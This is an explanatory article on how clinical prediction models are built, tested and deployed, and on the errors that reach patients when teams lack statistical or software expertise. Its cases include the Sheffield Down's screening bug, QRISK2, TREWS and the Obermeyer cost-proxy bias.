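# Machine learning in clinical research and hospitals when its users lack software and statistical training

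## How prediction models work in medicine and how their errors reach patients

In machine learning, a computer derives a rule from past examples instead of following one that a person wrote. In medicine the result is usually a clinical prediction model, a formula or program that turns facts about a patient, such as age, blood pressure or a scan, into an estimated risk or a classification. Diagnostic models estimate whether the patient has a disease now, and prognostic models estimate what will happen later. Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024) give two prognostic examples in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*: the ISARIC 4C model, which estimates the risk that a person with acute COVID-19 will deteriorate, and PREDICT, which estimates five-year survival for women with early breast cancer. Some models use very few inputs. Mirels' score, which doctors use to judge whether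 a cancer that has spread to a bone will break it, uses four.

Many of the people who build, publish, buy and use these models are domain experts, meaning people trained in the subject under study (here clinicians and medical researchers). Many of them have never studied statistics or software engineering. Specialists in those fields also make mistakes with these models, often the same ones. But so much of this work is now published that there are many opportunities for errors of every kind. Arshi, Wynants and colleagues (2025), in *Number of Publications on New Clinical Prediction Models*, screened a random sample of 10,660 articles and estimated from it that researchers had published nearly 250,000 articles developing such models by 2024. Their search terms predate the boom in machine learning, so the true figure may be higher.

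### Who builds, buys and uses the models

Most published models are never used on a ward, and hospitals get most of their models from other sources. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) analysed a national survey of US hospitals. In 2024, 71% of responding hospitals ran prediction models inside their electronic health record (EHR), the software that stores patient data. Of these hospitals, 80% had models from the company that sold them the EHR, 52% had models from another company and 50% had built some themselves. The shares overlap because a hospital can use more than one source.

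Hospitals in larger systems used prediction models at more than twice the rate of independent ones (86% against 37%), and 90% of the market-leading electronic health record vendor's customers had them, against 50% of other hospitals. About nine in ten hospitals with models applied them to inpatients, typically to predict who would get worse. Use for billing grew fastest, from 36% to 61% of these hospitals in a year. Only about half of hospitals replied to the survey, usually through their chief information officer, so it gives little information about what nurses know of the scores they see, and nurses may have had no part in choosing or checking the models.

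### Training and testing

To build a model, developers collect training data, the records of past patients whose outcomes they know. They choose the predictors, and software adjusts the weight of each one until the model's estimates match the known outcomes as closely as possible. The developers then measure the model's performance on test data, the records of patients who were not in the training data.

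Researchers usually report a prediction model's performance as an AUROC, the probability that the model gives a higher score to a random patient with the condition than to a random patient without it. Random guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect model gets 1.

Separate test data matter because of overfitting, in which a model with many adjustable parts and few patients learns chance patterns that do not recur in other patients. Collins and colleagues showed this with the records of 20,207 trauma patients, 3,089 of whom died in hospital within 28 days. They gave their models four real predictors (age, sex, blood pressure and a coma score) and ten fake ones unrelated to death. They then drew repeated samples of between 200 and 10,000 patients, fitted a model to each, and tested it on the same patients. A model fitted to all the records had an AUROC of 0.815. In the small samples, the apparent AUROC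 ranged from 0.7 to just under 1 and was on average much too high. The standard name for this gap between apparent and true performance is "optimism" (Efthimiou, Seo and colleagues, 2024, *Developing clinical prediction models*).

Beginners' guides make the choice of testing method seem more settled than it is. *Lessons and tips for designing a machine learning study using EHR data* (Arbet, Brokamp and colleagues, 2020), written for clinicians, describes the typical approach as randomly assigning 80% of patients to training and 20% to testing. Collins and colleagues advise against this because in a small dataset both parts are too small, in a very large one there is little overfitting to detect, and researchers who dislike the result can split the data again. They prefer methods that reuse all the data. In cross-validation, for example, the developers divide the records into perhaps ten groups,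 build a temporary model on nine, test it on the tenth, and repeat until every group has been used for testing. Whatever the method, the test is worthless if development uses information that would not be available in real use (data leakage).

All of this is internal validation, since the patients come from the same source as the training data. External validation tests the finished model on patients from another place or period. *The validation of prediction models deserves more recognition* (Mansmann and Ön, 2025) treats it as the check on whether a model works outside the setting in which it was developed. Few studies do this. *AI and Machine Learning Terminology in Medicine, Psychology, and Social Sciences* (Cao, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) cites a review of 152 machine-learning studies in which 87% had internal validation only.

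### From a score to an alert

Someone generally has to set a hospital tool's alert threshold, the score at or above which it flags a patient. Suppose a tool monitors 1,000 patients, 50 of whom have the condition it predicts. Its sensitivity is 80%, meaning it flags 80% of the patients who have the condition. Its specificity is 90%, meaning it leaves unflagged 90% of the patients who do not.

| | Have the condition | Do not have it | Total |
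|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 40 | 95 | 135 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 855 | 865 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The tool correctly flags 40 of the 50 sick patients (80%) and wrongly flags 95 of the 950 healthy ones (10%). Of its 135 alerts, 40 are right, and that share, about 30%, is the positive predictive value (PPV). A doctor who assumes that an alert is probably false is therefore correct about seven times in ten, even though the tool is working as its makers promised. False alerts outnumber correct ones because there are so many more healthy patients than sick ones.

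The PPV therefore depends on how common the condition is where the hospital uses the tool. If only 10 patients in 1,000 had the condition, the same sensitivity and specificity would give 8 true alerts and 99 false ones, a PPV of about 7%. If 490 had it, the PPV would be 88%. Accuracy is misleading in the table above, because the tool classifies 89.5% of patients correctly, while a tool that never flagged anybody would classify 95% correctly.

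Lowering the threshold would catch some of the ten missed patients but add more false alerts. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, argue that choosing the threshold is a medical decision and that it is a mistake to search for the one with the best statistics. Their example is ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant, which surgeons can use to choose between advanced and conservative surgery. Guidance often recommends a threshold of 10%, which means accepting up to nine unnecessary advanced operations for each one on a woman who has cancer. Clinicians from different countries put the acceptable threshold anywhere from 5% (nineteen unnecessary operations per necessary one) to 40% (three for every two). Settling that disagreement requires clinical expertise, not statistical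 skill.

The AUROC depends only on how a model ranks patients, so it doesn't show whether the predicted risks are accurate. ADNEX had an AUROC of 0.91 in a test on 894 women. Van Calster and colleagues point out that dividing all of its probabilities by 100 would leave the AUROC unchanged, although no woman would then reach the 10% threshold. Models therefore need separate checks for calibration (whether predicted risks match observed frequencies) and net benefit (whether the true alerts are worth the false ones).

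### What statistical and software training add

Statisticians contribute knowledge of study design, including which patients the data describe and which they leave out. Efthimiou and colleagues mention a study in which only about 20% of people with schizophrenia spectrum disorders would have qualified for a typical clinical trial, and the rest were more likely to be hospitalized. A model built on trial data could therefore look excellent and still underestimate the risk for most real patients.

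A statistician also checks how uncertain each estimate is. The 80% sensitivity in the table rests on 50 patients, and by a standard calculation its 95% confidence interval runs from about 67% to 89%. *Creating strong predictive models in oncology* (Gensheimer, 2026) shows how easily researchers overlook this uncertainty, using a paper picked at random from one week's output. The paper's model used CT scans to predict which lung tumours would disappear after radiation, with a reported AUROC of 0.86. The study had 80 tumours and at least 112 candidate predictors. About 26 tumours in the training data had failed to respond, and about six in the test data. A reader with statistical training would give the 0.86 little weight because the test data included so few tumours that failed to respond. Gensheimer, a radiation oncologist who has worked on such papers himself, calls the study fairly typical.

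When users read about validation, training helps mostly by making them suspicious of the word. Collins and colleagues consider it "unhelpful and arguably misleading" to call a model validated merely because someone has run a validation study, since the model may have performed poorly in that study.

Software training teaches people to check that a program does what they intended. Version control keeps a dated record of every change, so a team can identify which version produced a result and go back to it. Tests are small programs that run the code on cases with known answers and raise an error when the output is wrong. In code review, a second person reads the code before anyone relies on it. Access control limits who can see patient records or change the program. These practices don't improve a model's AUROC, which may be why researchers working alone find them easy to skip.

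### Four routes from error to harm

A wrong output does not have to hurt anyone, since a doctor may notice it and carry on. A correct output can still do damage if it sends more people to a clinic than the clinic can see. Sebin and Karaman Sebin (2026), in *From model failure to system harm*, therefore follow each fault through what the software does with it, how staff respond and what care changes as a result. Errors reach patients by four main routes:

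1. A false finding in a study leads researchers to run a trial, or doctors to choose a treatment, that sound analysis would not have supported.
2. A weak model misdirects care, as when an algorithm that used past spending as a stand-in for medical need underestimated how ill Black patients were.
3. A fault in the software or the data makes even a good model give wrong outputs.
4. False alarms use up the attention of staff, who accept fewer alerts the more often the alerts repeat.

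### Injury, plausible harm and waste

Writers on medical AI often fail to distinguish between injuries traced to a tool, plausible but unproven harm, and unsuccessful research, though the evidence for each is quite different.

Prediction software far simpler than modern machine learning has harmed patients. In 2000 the Northern General Hospital in Sheffield used a program to estimate the risk that a pregnant woman's baby had Down's syndrome. The millennium bug made it miscalculate the mothers' ages, and from January to May the hospital told about 150 women at high risk that their risk was low. According to The Independent's *Millennium bug caused error in Down's screening*, four women gave birth to babies with Down's syndrome and two others decided late to have abortions.

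Hospital staff noticed the problem months before it was fixed, according to Chozos's *Error handling in NHS screening programmes*. In January, a maternity sister at another hospital telephoned the laboratory repeatedly because too few high-risk results were coming back. The person who had done the laboratory's millennium testing dismissed the reports, and nobody logged them. A midwife at a third hospital raised the same concern from March and eventually wrote a formal letter. In May, staff corrected two wrong dates of birth and saw that the calculated risk did not change. The man who maintained the software then found and fixed the bug in 37 minutes. An automatic test that changed a birth date and checked the result would very likely have caught the bug in January.

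Cases this clear are rare, and official statistics do not show how often prediction errors harm patients. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* counts 489 adverse events reported to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for 36 devices: 458 malfunctions, 30 injuries and one death. These counts do not establish whether the AI caused any particular event. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* describes a blood-glucose monitor with 231 reported malfunctions, many of them due to user error, including one user's expired test strip. The reports also omit how many patients the devices served without incident, so nobody can calculate a rate. Recalls are a sign of hazard more than of injury. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, found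 that manufacturers had recalled 43 of 903 authorised devices, and that the most common problems among the recalled devices concerned how people used them.

The QRISK2 error is a more plausible example of harm. QRISK2 estimates a person's ten-year risk of heart attack or stroke, and British GPs use it to help decide whether to offer statins. In April 2016 the software company TPP discovered that its version had been misreading codes in patients' records. Writing for NHS England in *In full*, Geddes told affected practices that scores since 2009 might be wrong. The formula was correct, and GPs who entered the data by hand got the right score. Digital Health's *QRisk2 in TPP “fixed” but up to 270,000 patients affected* (2016) gives the scale in its headline. Most of the errors were probably small, and a small error matters mainly when it moves a patient across the treatment threshold, which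 was a 10% risk for statins. Some patients may well have missed statins they should have had or taken statins they did not need. But the UK regulator, the MHRA (2016), judged the overall risk to patients low, and neither its statement nor the NHS letter links any heart attack to the fault.

A model can give clearly harmful advice much more often than patients are injured by it. Sebin and Karaman Sebin describe 16 Kenyan clinics where reviewers judged that a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, had given actively harmful advice in 115 of 1,469 patient encounters. In 67 of those cases, the advice reached the final notes. A later randomised trial with 9,691 patients found no significant difference in treatment failure and no serious adverse event that investigators attributed to the tool. These results don't make the harmful advice acceptable, but it would have been wrong to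 count it as 115 injuries.

Wasted research is the most common of the three and the easiest to overlook. During the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers published over 1,000 papers on detecting the infection from chest X-rays with deep learning, a form of machine learning. Gensheimer knows of no hospital that used such a model, and a nasal swab already gave a quick and accurate answer. Arshi and colleagues cite an older study of 127 models in which the chance of external validation within five years was 16%. In their own sample, two-thirds of the papers that developed a regression model did not report the final model, so nobody else could have tested it. Unused models don't injure patients, but developing them uses money and patients' data, and they make the few good models harder to find.

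## What clinicians, statisticians and engineers each bring to the team

A team that wants to build or adopt a prediction model needs expertise from at least three professions. Clinicians, including the nurses who will receive the alerts, know which patients the model should cover, what staff would do differently after an alert, and how many false alerts a ward can tolerate. A statistician knows how many patients the study needs and how to test the result fairly. A software engineer makes sure that the program does the intended calculation on the data that actually arrive from the hospital's records. One person can fill two of these roles, and occasionally all three, but problems arise when a team doesn't notice that one is missing.

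### How clinicians and data scientists go wrong

*Balancing between A and I* (Pedersen, Johansen and Thomsen, 2025) argues that studies of cancer prediction models tend to be strong in medicine or data science, but rarely both. Data scientists often build the model skilfully and document the algorithm well, but the model may be of no use in a clinic, and they may not report which patient features lead to a high predicted risk. Clinicians tend to ask a relevant question but then mishandle the data, build a model that performs poorly, or describe their methods too vaguely for anyone to check.

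Pedersen and colleagues describe a model that was supposed to predict how long young people with cancer would live after their first tumour. Its developers included information about second and third tumours, which nobody has on the day of the first diagnosis. A patient also has to live for a while to get a second tumour, so the input revealed part of the outcome and made the model look better than it was. Pedersen and colleagues attribute the mistake to a poor understanding of clinical reality, though a statistician might equally call it a basic error in handling time. They also point out that people appear in hospital records because they needed care. An engineer who trains a model on a large set of such records may not realise how few healthy people are in it.

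This is an opinion piece by researchers in clinical epidemiology and oncology. Their description is plausible, but they did not count how often each group makes each mistake.

### What clinicians can build without coding

Automated machine learning (AutoML) software chooses and trains a model with little or no coding by the user, so researchers can use it to test what clinicians can do without engineers. Livia Faes and colleagues published an early experiment of this kind in The Lancet Digital Health in 2019, which is described in Health Imaging's *Non-experts can create AI to classify radiology images*. Two physicians with no experience of deep learning spent ten hours studying the basics, then gave an AutoML system five public collections of medical images: retinal photographs, cross-sectional retinal scans, pictures of skin lesions, chest X-rays of children, and chest X-rays of adults.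 For each collection, the software searched for a suitable network design and trained a classifier.

On two-class tasks, the classifiers' sensitivity ranged from 73.3% to 97% and their specificity from 67% to 100%. Specialists' published models had similar results, although Faes and colleagues did not have specialists work on the same task. With more than two classes, sensitivity fell as low as 38%. These figures all came from internal tests. In an external test, the best model had a sensitivity of 49% and a PPV of 52%, so it missed about half the cases, and about half of its alerts were wrong. Faes and colleagues warned that their other results might also be too optimistic, because they could not test every model on outside data.

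Medical AI often does worse in a new place, so the weak external result does not prove that the physicians' inexperience was to blame. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* (Mirugwe, 2026) describes an algorithm for diabetic eye disease whose sensitivity fell from 87% in validation to 60–80% in public health settings in northern India, partly because the cameras there took poorer pictures.

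In an editorial accompanying the experiment, Tom Pollard of MIT and colleagues cautiously shared the hope that easier tools would improve care, but warned against bypassing mathematical, statistical and programming expertise. They argued that a user who relies on a few simple performance figures can't judge the rest of a model's development, and that wrong results would harm patients if doctors acted on them.

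Some later results are better than readers of the editorial might expect. *No-Code Platform-Based Deep-Learning Models for Prediction of Colorectal Polyp Histology* describes models built with three software packages that users operate by clicking icons. The models sorted colonoscopy images into four tissue types at least as accurately as conventionally coded models, and their performance held up on several external test sets. However, the choice of software matters. In *Code-free deep learning for multi-modality medical image classification*, Korot, Guan and colleagues tried six platforms on four collections of images. The average F1 score, which combines sensitivity and PPV into one figure with a maximum of 100, ranged from 72.0 for Apple's platform to 93.9 for Amazon's. A clinician who had tried only one platform would not have known how well the others performed.

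*Deploy your own machine learning model with no coding expertise* (Singh and Agrawal, 2025) comes closer to what Pollard and colleagues feared. Two hospital residents, one in internal medicine and one in psychiatry, built a polyp detector from 100 colonoscopy images, keeping only ten for testing. They reported an average precision of 100%, a PPV of 64.5% and a sensitivity of 54.5%. Average precision summarises a model's performance over all thresholds, and 100% means that every real polyp got a higher score than every false one. No single threshold could then produce both of the other figures, so the three cannot all describe the same predictions judged by the same rule. The residents do not discuss the inconsistency, and they conclude that the model was "deployed for real-time clinical application". In practice, they had put it online, where it could process new images.

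In *Code-Free Automated Machine Learning for Referable Glaucoma Classification From Retinal Fundus Photographs*, Bachir, Bachir and colleagues (2026) gave Google's platform 9,540 retinal photographs, and in under two hours it produced a classifier for glaucoma serious enough to refer. On 954 test images, it correctly classified 91% of those with glaucoma and 94% of those without. They described the work as a feasibility test and said the model needed external validation before any clinical use.

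Even so, two features of their data probably make the model look better than it is. They divided the collection by image rather than by patient, so photographs of the same person may have been in both the training and the test data. Half of the photographs also showed glaucoma, which would not happen in screening. If 30 of every 1,000 people screened had glaucoma, the same sensitivity and specificity would give about 27 correct referrals and 58 unnecessary ones, a PPV of about 32%.

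*Democratizing Artificial Intelligence Imaging Analysis With Automated Machine Learning* (Thirunavukarasu, 2023), a tutorial for clinicians, recommends dividing the data by hand and by patient. With an automatic split, users may not know which images are in which set. Automated machine learning (AutoML) software can choose, tune and train the network, but the user still has to find representative images, check their labels and obtain outside data. AutoML thus replaces much of the programmer's work but leaves the user with the decisions a statistician would have advised on. The same is true of vibe coding, in which an AI system writes the program from a description.

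The success of projects labelled AutoML may also depend heavily on experienced analysts. *Methodological Approaches to and Reported Performance of Applications of Automated Machine Learning* covers 13 studies of diabetes risk, of which only two used a fully automated process and ten relied mostly on manual work.

### TREWS, a sepsis tool that clinicians helped design

The Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), developed at Johns Hopkins University, uses a patient's electronic record to estimate whether they are developing sepsis, a whole-body inflammatory response that damages the organs. Clinicians and the hospital's quality and safety team told the TREWS developers that doctors may reject an alert if they can't yet see anything wrong with the patient. The developers therefore made TREWS wait for a sign of organ dysfunction before it alerted anyone, although developers of such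 tools usually try to detect sepsis as early as possible. Staff could also have the alert sensitivity adjusted to suit their patients.

*Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* (Henry, Kornfield and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with 20 doctors and nurses who used TREWS, a sepsis alert based on machine learning, at a 285-bed hospital. None of them fully understood how it worked, and some wrongly believed that it checked measurements against fixed limits, as the hospital's previous sepsis alert had done. They had nevertheless come to trust TREWS by watching it work, hearing from colleagues and questioning the developers. One emergency physician said that the system "can't help you with what it can't see", and the clinicians still relied on their own examination of the patient.

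Over two years at five hospitals, TREWS produced 31,591 alerts, and staff recorded an evaluation of 89% of them. Henry and colleagues write that the response rate for most such systems is between 6% and 45%. TREWS had a sensitivity of 82%. Staff confirmed sepsis in 38% of the alerts they evaluated, so by this measure most alerts were still false, but fewer than 20% of similar rule-based alerts at other hospitals had been correct.

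A separate study examined patient outcomes. TREWS monitored 590,736 people at the five hospitals, and the main analysis covered 6,877 patients with sepsis whom it had flagged before they received antibiotics. After adjustment for how ill the patients were, in-hospital mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower among those whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours than among the rest, a relative reduction of 18.7%.

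However, the researchers did not randomise anyone. TREWS monitored all of these patients, and they compared quick and slow responses to its alerts. A quick response might mean that the ward was well staffed that day or that the patient's sepsis was easy to recognise. Either could affect survival, and statistical adjustment can account for such differences only if somebody recorded them.

Mirugwe calls this study a trial and considers the clinicians' part in the design a major reason TREWS did better than the Epic Sepsis Model, a widely used tool with alerts that staff at one health system mostly ignored. But Mirugwe also lists other differences, including the training data, the definition of what each system predicts and the support each had from hospitals. TREWS is a good example of clinicians improving a design, but it can't show how much of the result was due to them, especially since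 the team also had strong computer scientists. The affiliations in the interview study also include Bayesian Health, which now sells the system.

### Does a lack of training cause the errors?

The usual explanation for bad statistics in medical papers is that health professionals do the analysis themselves without understanding it. *Linear regression reporting practices for health researchers, a cross-sectional meta-research study* repeats this explanation and adds that many projects involve a biostatistician too late or not at all. It cites the statistician Ronald Fisher, who compared consulting a statistician after an experiment to asking for a post-mortem, which can perhaps explain why the experiment failed.

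If this is right, papers with a statistician among the authors should be better. *The incremental value of the contribution of a biostatistician* (Held, Steigmiller and colleagues, 2022) compared 95 papers co-authored by members of a group of 13 biostatisticians in Zurich with 95 papers from the same university and its hospitals that had no author from the group. Raters who could not see the authors' names scored each paper from 0 to 11 on matters such as sample size, missing data and statistical methods. Papers with an author from the group scored 1.60 points higher on average (95% confidence interval 0.92 to 2.28). For prediction studies the difference was 2.08 points, but with only 12 papers in each group this estimate was imprecise (95% confidence interval 0.12 to 4.04).

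The score mainly measures how fully the authors described their work, and the biostatisticians chose what it should include. Researchers who seek out a statistician may also have been more careful anyway. But some papers in the comparison group may have had a statistician from elsewhere, which would make the true difference larger than the one measured. Held and colleagues recorded who was on each author list but not what the clinicians had studied, so their results provide little evidence on whether training clinicians would have the same effect.

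*A systematic review of cluster randomised trials in residential facilities* provides more direct evidence on errors of method. It covers 73 reports of trials that randomised whole care homes instead of individual residents. People in the same home tend to resemble each other, and an analysis that ignores this exaggerates how certain the result is. Trials with a statistician or similar specialist as co-author had about three times the odds of accounting for this correctly in the analysis (odds ratio 3.2, 95% confidence interval 1.2 to 8.5). For the sample size calculation, the odds ratio was 5.4, with a very wide interval of 1.1 to 26.0. The evidence on bias in recruiting residents was inconclusive, perhaps because statisticians have less control over what happens in a care home than over the calculations.

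Most other studies of statisticians in clinical trials have had similar results. *Scoping review on interventions to improve adherence to reporting guidelines* lists three that linked their involvement to better reporting and one that did not. Cobo, Selva-O'Callagham and colleagues (2007), in *Statistical Reviewers Improve Reporting in Biomedical Articles*, ran a randomised trial, but it tested adding a statistician to peer review, which takes place after the study is over. Fisher's complaint was that statisticians were consulted that late.

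So statisticians probably help, but that doesn't mean technical training in general prevents these errors, and research by computer scientists suggests it doesn't. In *An Audit of Machine Learning Experiments on Software Defect Prediction*, Destefanis, Yousefi and colleagues (2026) examined a random sample of 101 computer science papers from 2019 to 2023 on models that predict which parts of a program contain bugs. They checked each paper for nine kinds of problem and found 427 problems in total, with a median of four per paper. Only one paper had none.

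Not all of the 427 problems are serious. Fifty were that a paper was behind a paywall, and the most common problem in study design was the use of measures the auditors consider misleading, such as the F1 score. But 31 papers had no clear test on data outside the training set, which is about the most basic precaution in machine learning. Of the 46 papers that used significance tests, 18 did not correct for running many of them, although every extra test adds another chance of a false positive. Only 19 papers linked to their code. Two papers contained bizarre phrases such as "novel insects" for new bugs, usually a sign that someone has used machine translation to disguise copied text.

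The audit did not include papers by clinicians, so it can't show whether they make more mistakes than computer scientists. It does show that people can publish in computer science and still design experiments badly. Incentives may be part of the reason. Destefanis and colleagues found no improvement over the five years and no clear sign that papers with more problems were cited less, so authors had little incentive to avoid those problems. A clinician who learned to program but worked under the same incentives might well produce papers with the same problems.

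### Whether to train, recruit, use simpler tools or buy

Of the options, bringing in a statistician before data collection has the most evidence to support it, so a research group with money for one addition should probably start there. However, statisticians and data scientists are scarce. Thirunavukarasu adds that people from different fields can struggle to understand each other, and that privacy rules make it harder to share patient data with collaborators.

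The evidence for including a research software engineer, a programmer who works as part of a research team, comes more from incidents such as the Sheffield Down's syndrome fault than from comparative studies. An engineer matters most when a model will run on live patient data. For a one-off analysis, having a second person read the code may be enough.

An advantage of training clinicians is that they already know the patients and will still be there when the project ends. But how much training they need depends on the job. Ten hours was enough for two physicians to produce working classifiers, and staff could use TREWS without understanding its algorithm. Neither case shows that a short course can teach someone to design a sound study. A more realistic aim is to teach clinicians to recognise a doubtful result and know when to ask for help.

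Simplified tools such as AutoML are quick and leave fewer opportunities for programming mistakes. Thirunavukarasu recommends them for teaching and for trying out an idea before a team commits serious resources. They would be safer if they also prevented design mistakes, for example by blocking any split that puts the same patient in both the training and test data. Google's platform let Bachir and colleagues split their data by image rather than by patient, and it did not show them what kind of network it had built. Rules on patient data may also prevent a hospital from using a commercial cloud service.

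Most US hospitals that use prediction models buy them, which spares them most of the engineering. TREWS is now a commercial product as well. Cleveland Clinic (2025) announced that thirteen of its hospitals were already using Bayesian Health's sepsis software, and the FDA cleared the company's sepsis device on 30 April 2026 (*510(k) Premarket Notification*, 2026). Such clearance means that the agency considers a device substantially equivalent to an existing one (CIDRAP, *FDA clears first AI-based early warning system for sepsis*).

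An AI device can have FDA authorisation without evidence that it helps patients. Shroff (2026), in *FDA-cleared AI devices rarely have patient outcome data*, reports that of 1,357 authorised devices, 34 had links to registered prospective trials and only three had been evaluated on outcomes such as death or readmission. A hospital that buys a model therefore still needs a clinician to decide what staff should do with its alerts, and someone with statistical training to check whether it works on the hospital's own patients.

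## Defining the question, the outcome and the data

Before fitting a model, the team has to decide what the model should predict, for which patients and from which records. Mistakes here are hard to find later, because those who test the model usually assume that the question and the data are sound.

### The decision behind the prediction

A complete question specifies who will act on the prediction, which patients it covers, when the model makes it, how far ahead it predicts and what staff do at present. For a sepsis alert, the question might be, "What is the risk, updated every hour, that an adult on a general ward will develop sepsis in the next 12 hours?" A nurse would use the answer to call a doctor sooner than the ward's current warning score would prompt. A team that leaves current practice out of the question may build an accurate model that gives the nurse no new information.

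According to Gensheimer, a model is useful only if it reliably beats the alternatives and somebody can improve care because of its result. Many papers describe models that fail the first condition. For example, researchers have often used CT scans to predict whether a lung cancer has a mutation in the EGFR gene, but sequencing a biopsy sample is a much stronger method. Sequencing also identifies the exact type of mutation, which the scan models can't predict and some newer treatments depend on.

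Even an excellent predictor can fail the second condition. Patients with throat cancer do much better if their tumour carries human papillomavirus, and for over 15 years doctors have tried to spare these patients side effects by treating them less intensively. In several prominent trials the less intensive treatment controlled the cancer less well, so they still get the same treatment as other patients with throat cancer.

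Some models described as predicting a disease only detect it. *Artificial Intelligence Algorithms for Early Detection and Risk Stratification of Type 2 Diabetes Mellitus* (2026) examines eight key studies. Four of them used inputs and diabetes status from the same point in time but presented the result as risk prediction. Such a model might help find undiagnosed diabetes, but it can't predict who will develop the disease within five years, because nobody followed the healthy participants to find out.

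### Time zero

Time zero is the moment when the model makes its prediction, and every input must exist by then. This rule is easy to break by accident because a researcher who opens an old hospital record sees the whole stay at once, with nothing to separate what staff knew on Monday from what they learned on Thursday.

The cancer-survival model that Pedersen and colleagues criticised for using information about later tumours broke this rule. In *Long-term survival and second malignant tumor prediction*, Zhang, Hart and colleagues (2023) used US registry data on 401,264 people whose first cancer came before the age of 40 to predict survival over the 30 years after that diagnosis. While preparing the data, they added columns that marked whether each person had developed a second, third or later tumour.

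Suppose, for example, that 1,000 people receive a first cancer diagnosis and 100 of them die within a year, before a second tumour could appear. Of the 900 survivors, 90 later develop a second tumour. In the finished registry, nobody with a mark in the second-tumour column died in the first year, while 100 of the 910 people without a mark did (11%). A model that used only this column would have an AUROC of 0.55 for death within a year. On the day of diagnosis, however, the column is empty for all 1,000 people. The model would give everyone the same 11% risk, and its AUROC would be 0.5, no better than chance.

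Zhang and colleagues reported a C-index of 92.9% for children, 94.2% for adolescents and 94.4% for young adults. The C-index, which is related to the AUROC, is the probability that, of two patients, the one who died sooner had the higher predicted risk. They divided the patients into training and test groups 100 times and averaged the results, but this couldn't reveal the problem because both groups had the same columns every time. Pedersen and colleagues did not measure how much the later tumours inflated the results. Only about 3% of the children and 10% of the young adults had a second tumour on record, so the fault may explain only part of the high figures.

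The developers could have left out the later tumours or moved time zero. A model for people who attend a check-up five years after diagnosis could use any tumour found by then, if its developers trained it only on people who were alive at five years and counted survival from that date.

Hospital timestamps cause subtler versions of the same error, which is one of several kinds of data leakage. Ganatra, Shamim and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning on the Pediatric Intensive Care (PIC) Database*, reviewed ten studies that used the records of one children's hospital. They point out that a nurse may start a dose at 10:17 but chart it against the 10:00 order. The input to a model predicting at 10:05 would then include a drug the child had not yet received. Hourly averages are risky too, because the average heart rate from 10:00 to 11:00 includes readings taken after 10:05.

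One of the ten studies, on deaths among children with respiratory disease, defined no time zero, so readers can't tell how much of the information its model used was recorded after the time of prediction. Another study's model predicted blood clots around catheters at set intervals before staff recognised them. Its AUROC was about the same 72 hours before recognition as 24 hours before, which suggests that staff could have up to three days to act.

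### Proxy outcomes

The outcome also needs a precise definition, and hospital records often don't contain one. Ganatra and colleagues note that the official criteria for sepsis changed while the children's hospital was collecting its data, so the same child could count as a case under one version but not another. In the diabetes review, the model with the highest AUROCs (0.96 in internal tests and 0.90 in external tests) was trained on people's own reports of whether they had diabetes. People with undiagnosed diabetes, whom early detection is meant to find, would therefore have counted as healthy.

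When developers can't measure the outcome they care about, they often predict a proxy, an outcome that is easier to measure. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines the best-known example, a commercial algorithm that US health systems used to choose patients for a programme offering extra nursing and appointments. The algorithm used a year of insurance claims, without data on race, to predict how much each patient would cost in the following year. Patients above the 97th percentile of predicted cost qualified automatically. For those above the 55th, the software prompted the patient's doctor to consider enrolling them.

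The researchers had records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients of a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. Patients with the same algorithm score went on to have almost the same costs in both groups. At the median score, costs were $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. But Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, they averaged 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. At any given score, they also had worse blood pressure, diabetes and anaemia.

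The explanation is that Black patients received less care. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, the health system spent $1,801 a year less on Black patients. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several possible reasons, including practical barriers to care, lower trust in the health system and the way doctors treat Black patients. Whatever the reasons, an algorithm that predicted costs accurately was bound to underestimate how ill Black patients were.

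To test the effect of the chosen outcome, the researchers trained three new models that differed only in what they predicted. The table describes the 3% of patients each model scored highest.

| Outcome predicted | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
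| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Predicting illness instead of cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the top group, but made the model somewhat worse at identifying patients with high costs. The study's most quoted figure, a larger rise in the Black share from 17.7% to 46.5%, comes from a simulation. The researchers replaced healthier White patients above the automatic cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until those at the margin were equally ill. This result is a better measure of the gap than of what a retrained model would achieve.

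Doctors' judgement did little to correct the problem. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2% were Black, compared with the 18.3% expected if patients with similar scores had been selected at random.

The algorithm's manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million of its own patients and confirmed the bias. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The researchers and the manufacturer then kept the same inputs and training process but had the algorithm predict an index combining health and cost instead of future cost. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

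A count of chronic conditions is still a proxy for illness, because it includes only conditions that a doctor has diagnosed. If Black patients see doctors less often, the count will understate their illness too. Cost is the right outcome to predict when a hospital wants to forecast its budget, but it was a mistake to use a forecast of spending to decide who needed help.

### Provenance and the COVID-19 imaging models

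A dataset's provenance is the record of who collected it, from which patients, where, when and how, and what others have done to it since. In the first months of the pandemic, many researchers trained models on public collections of chest scans with poor provenance. *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning to detect and prognosticate* (Roberts, Driggs and colleagues, 2020) reviewed this work up to early October 2020. In the version published in 2021, the review found 2,212 papers, kept 415 after screening titles and abstracts, and examined 62 in detail. None of the 62 models was of potential clinical use.

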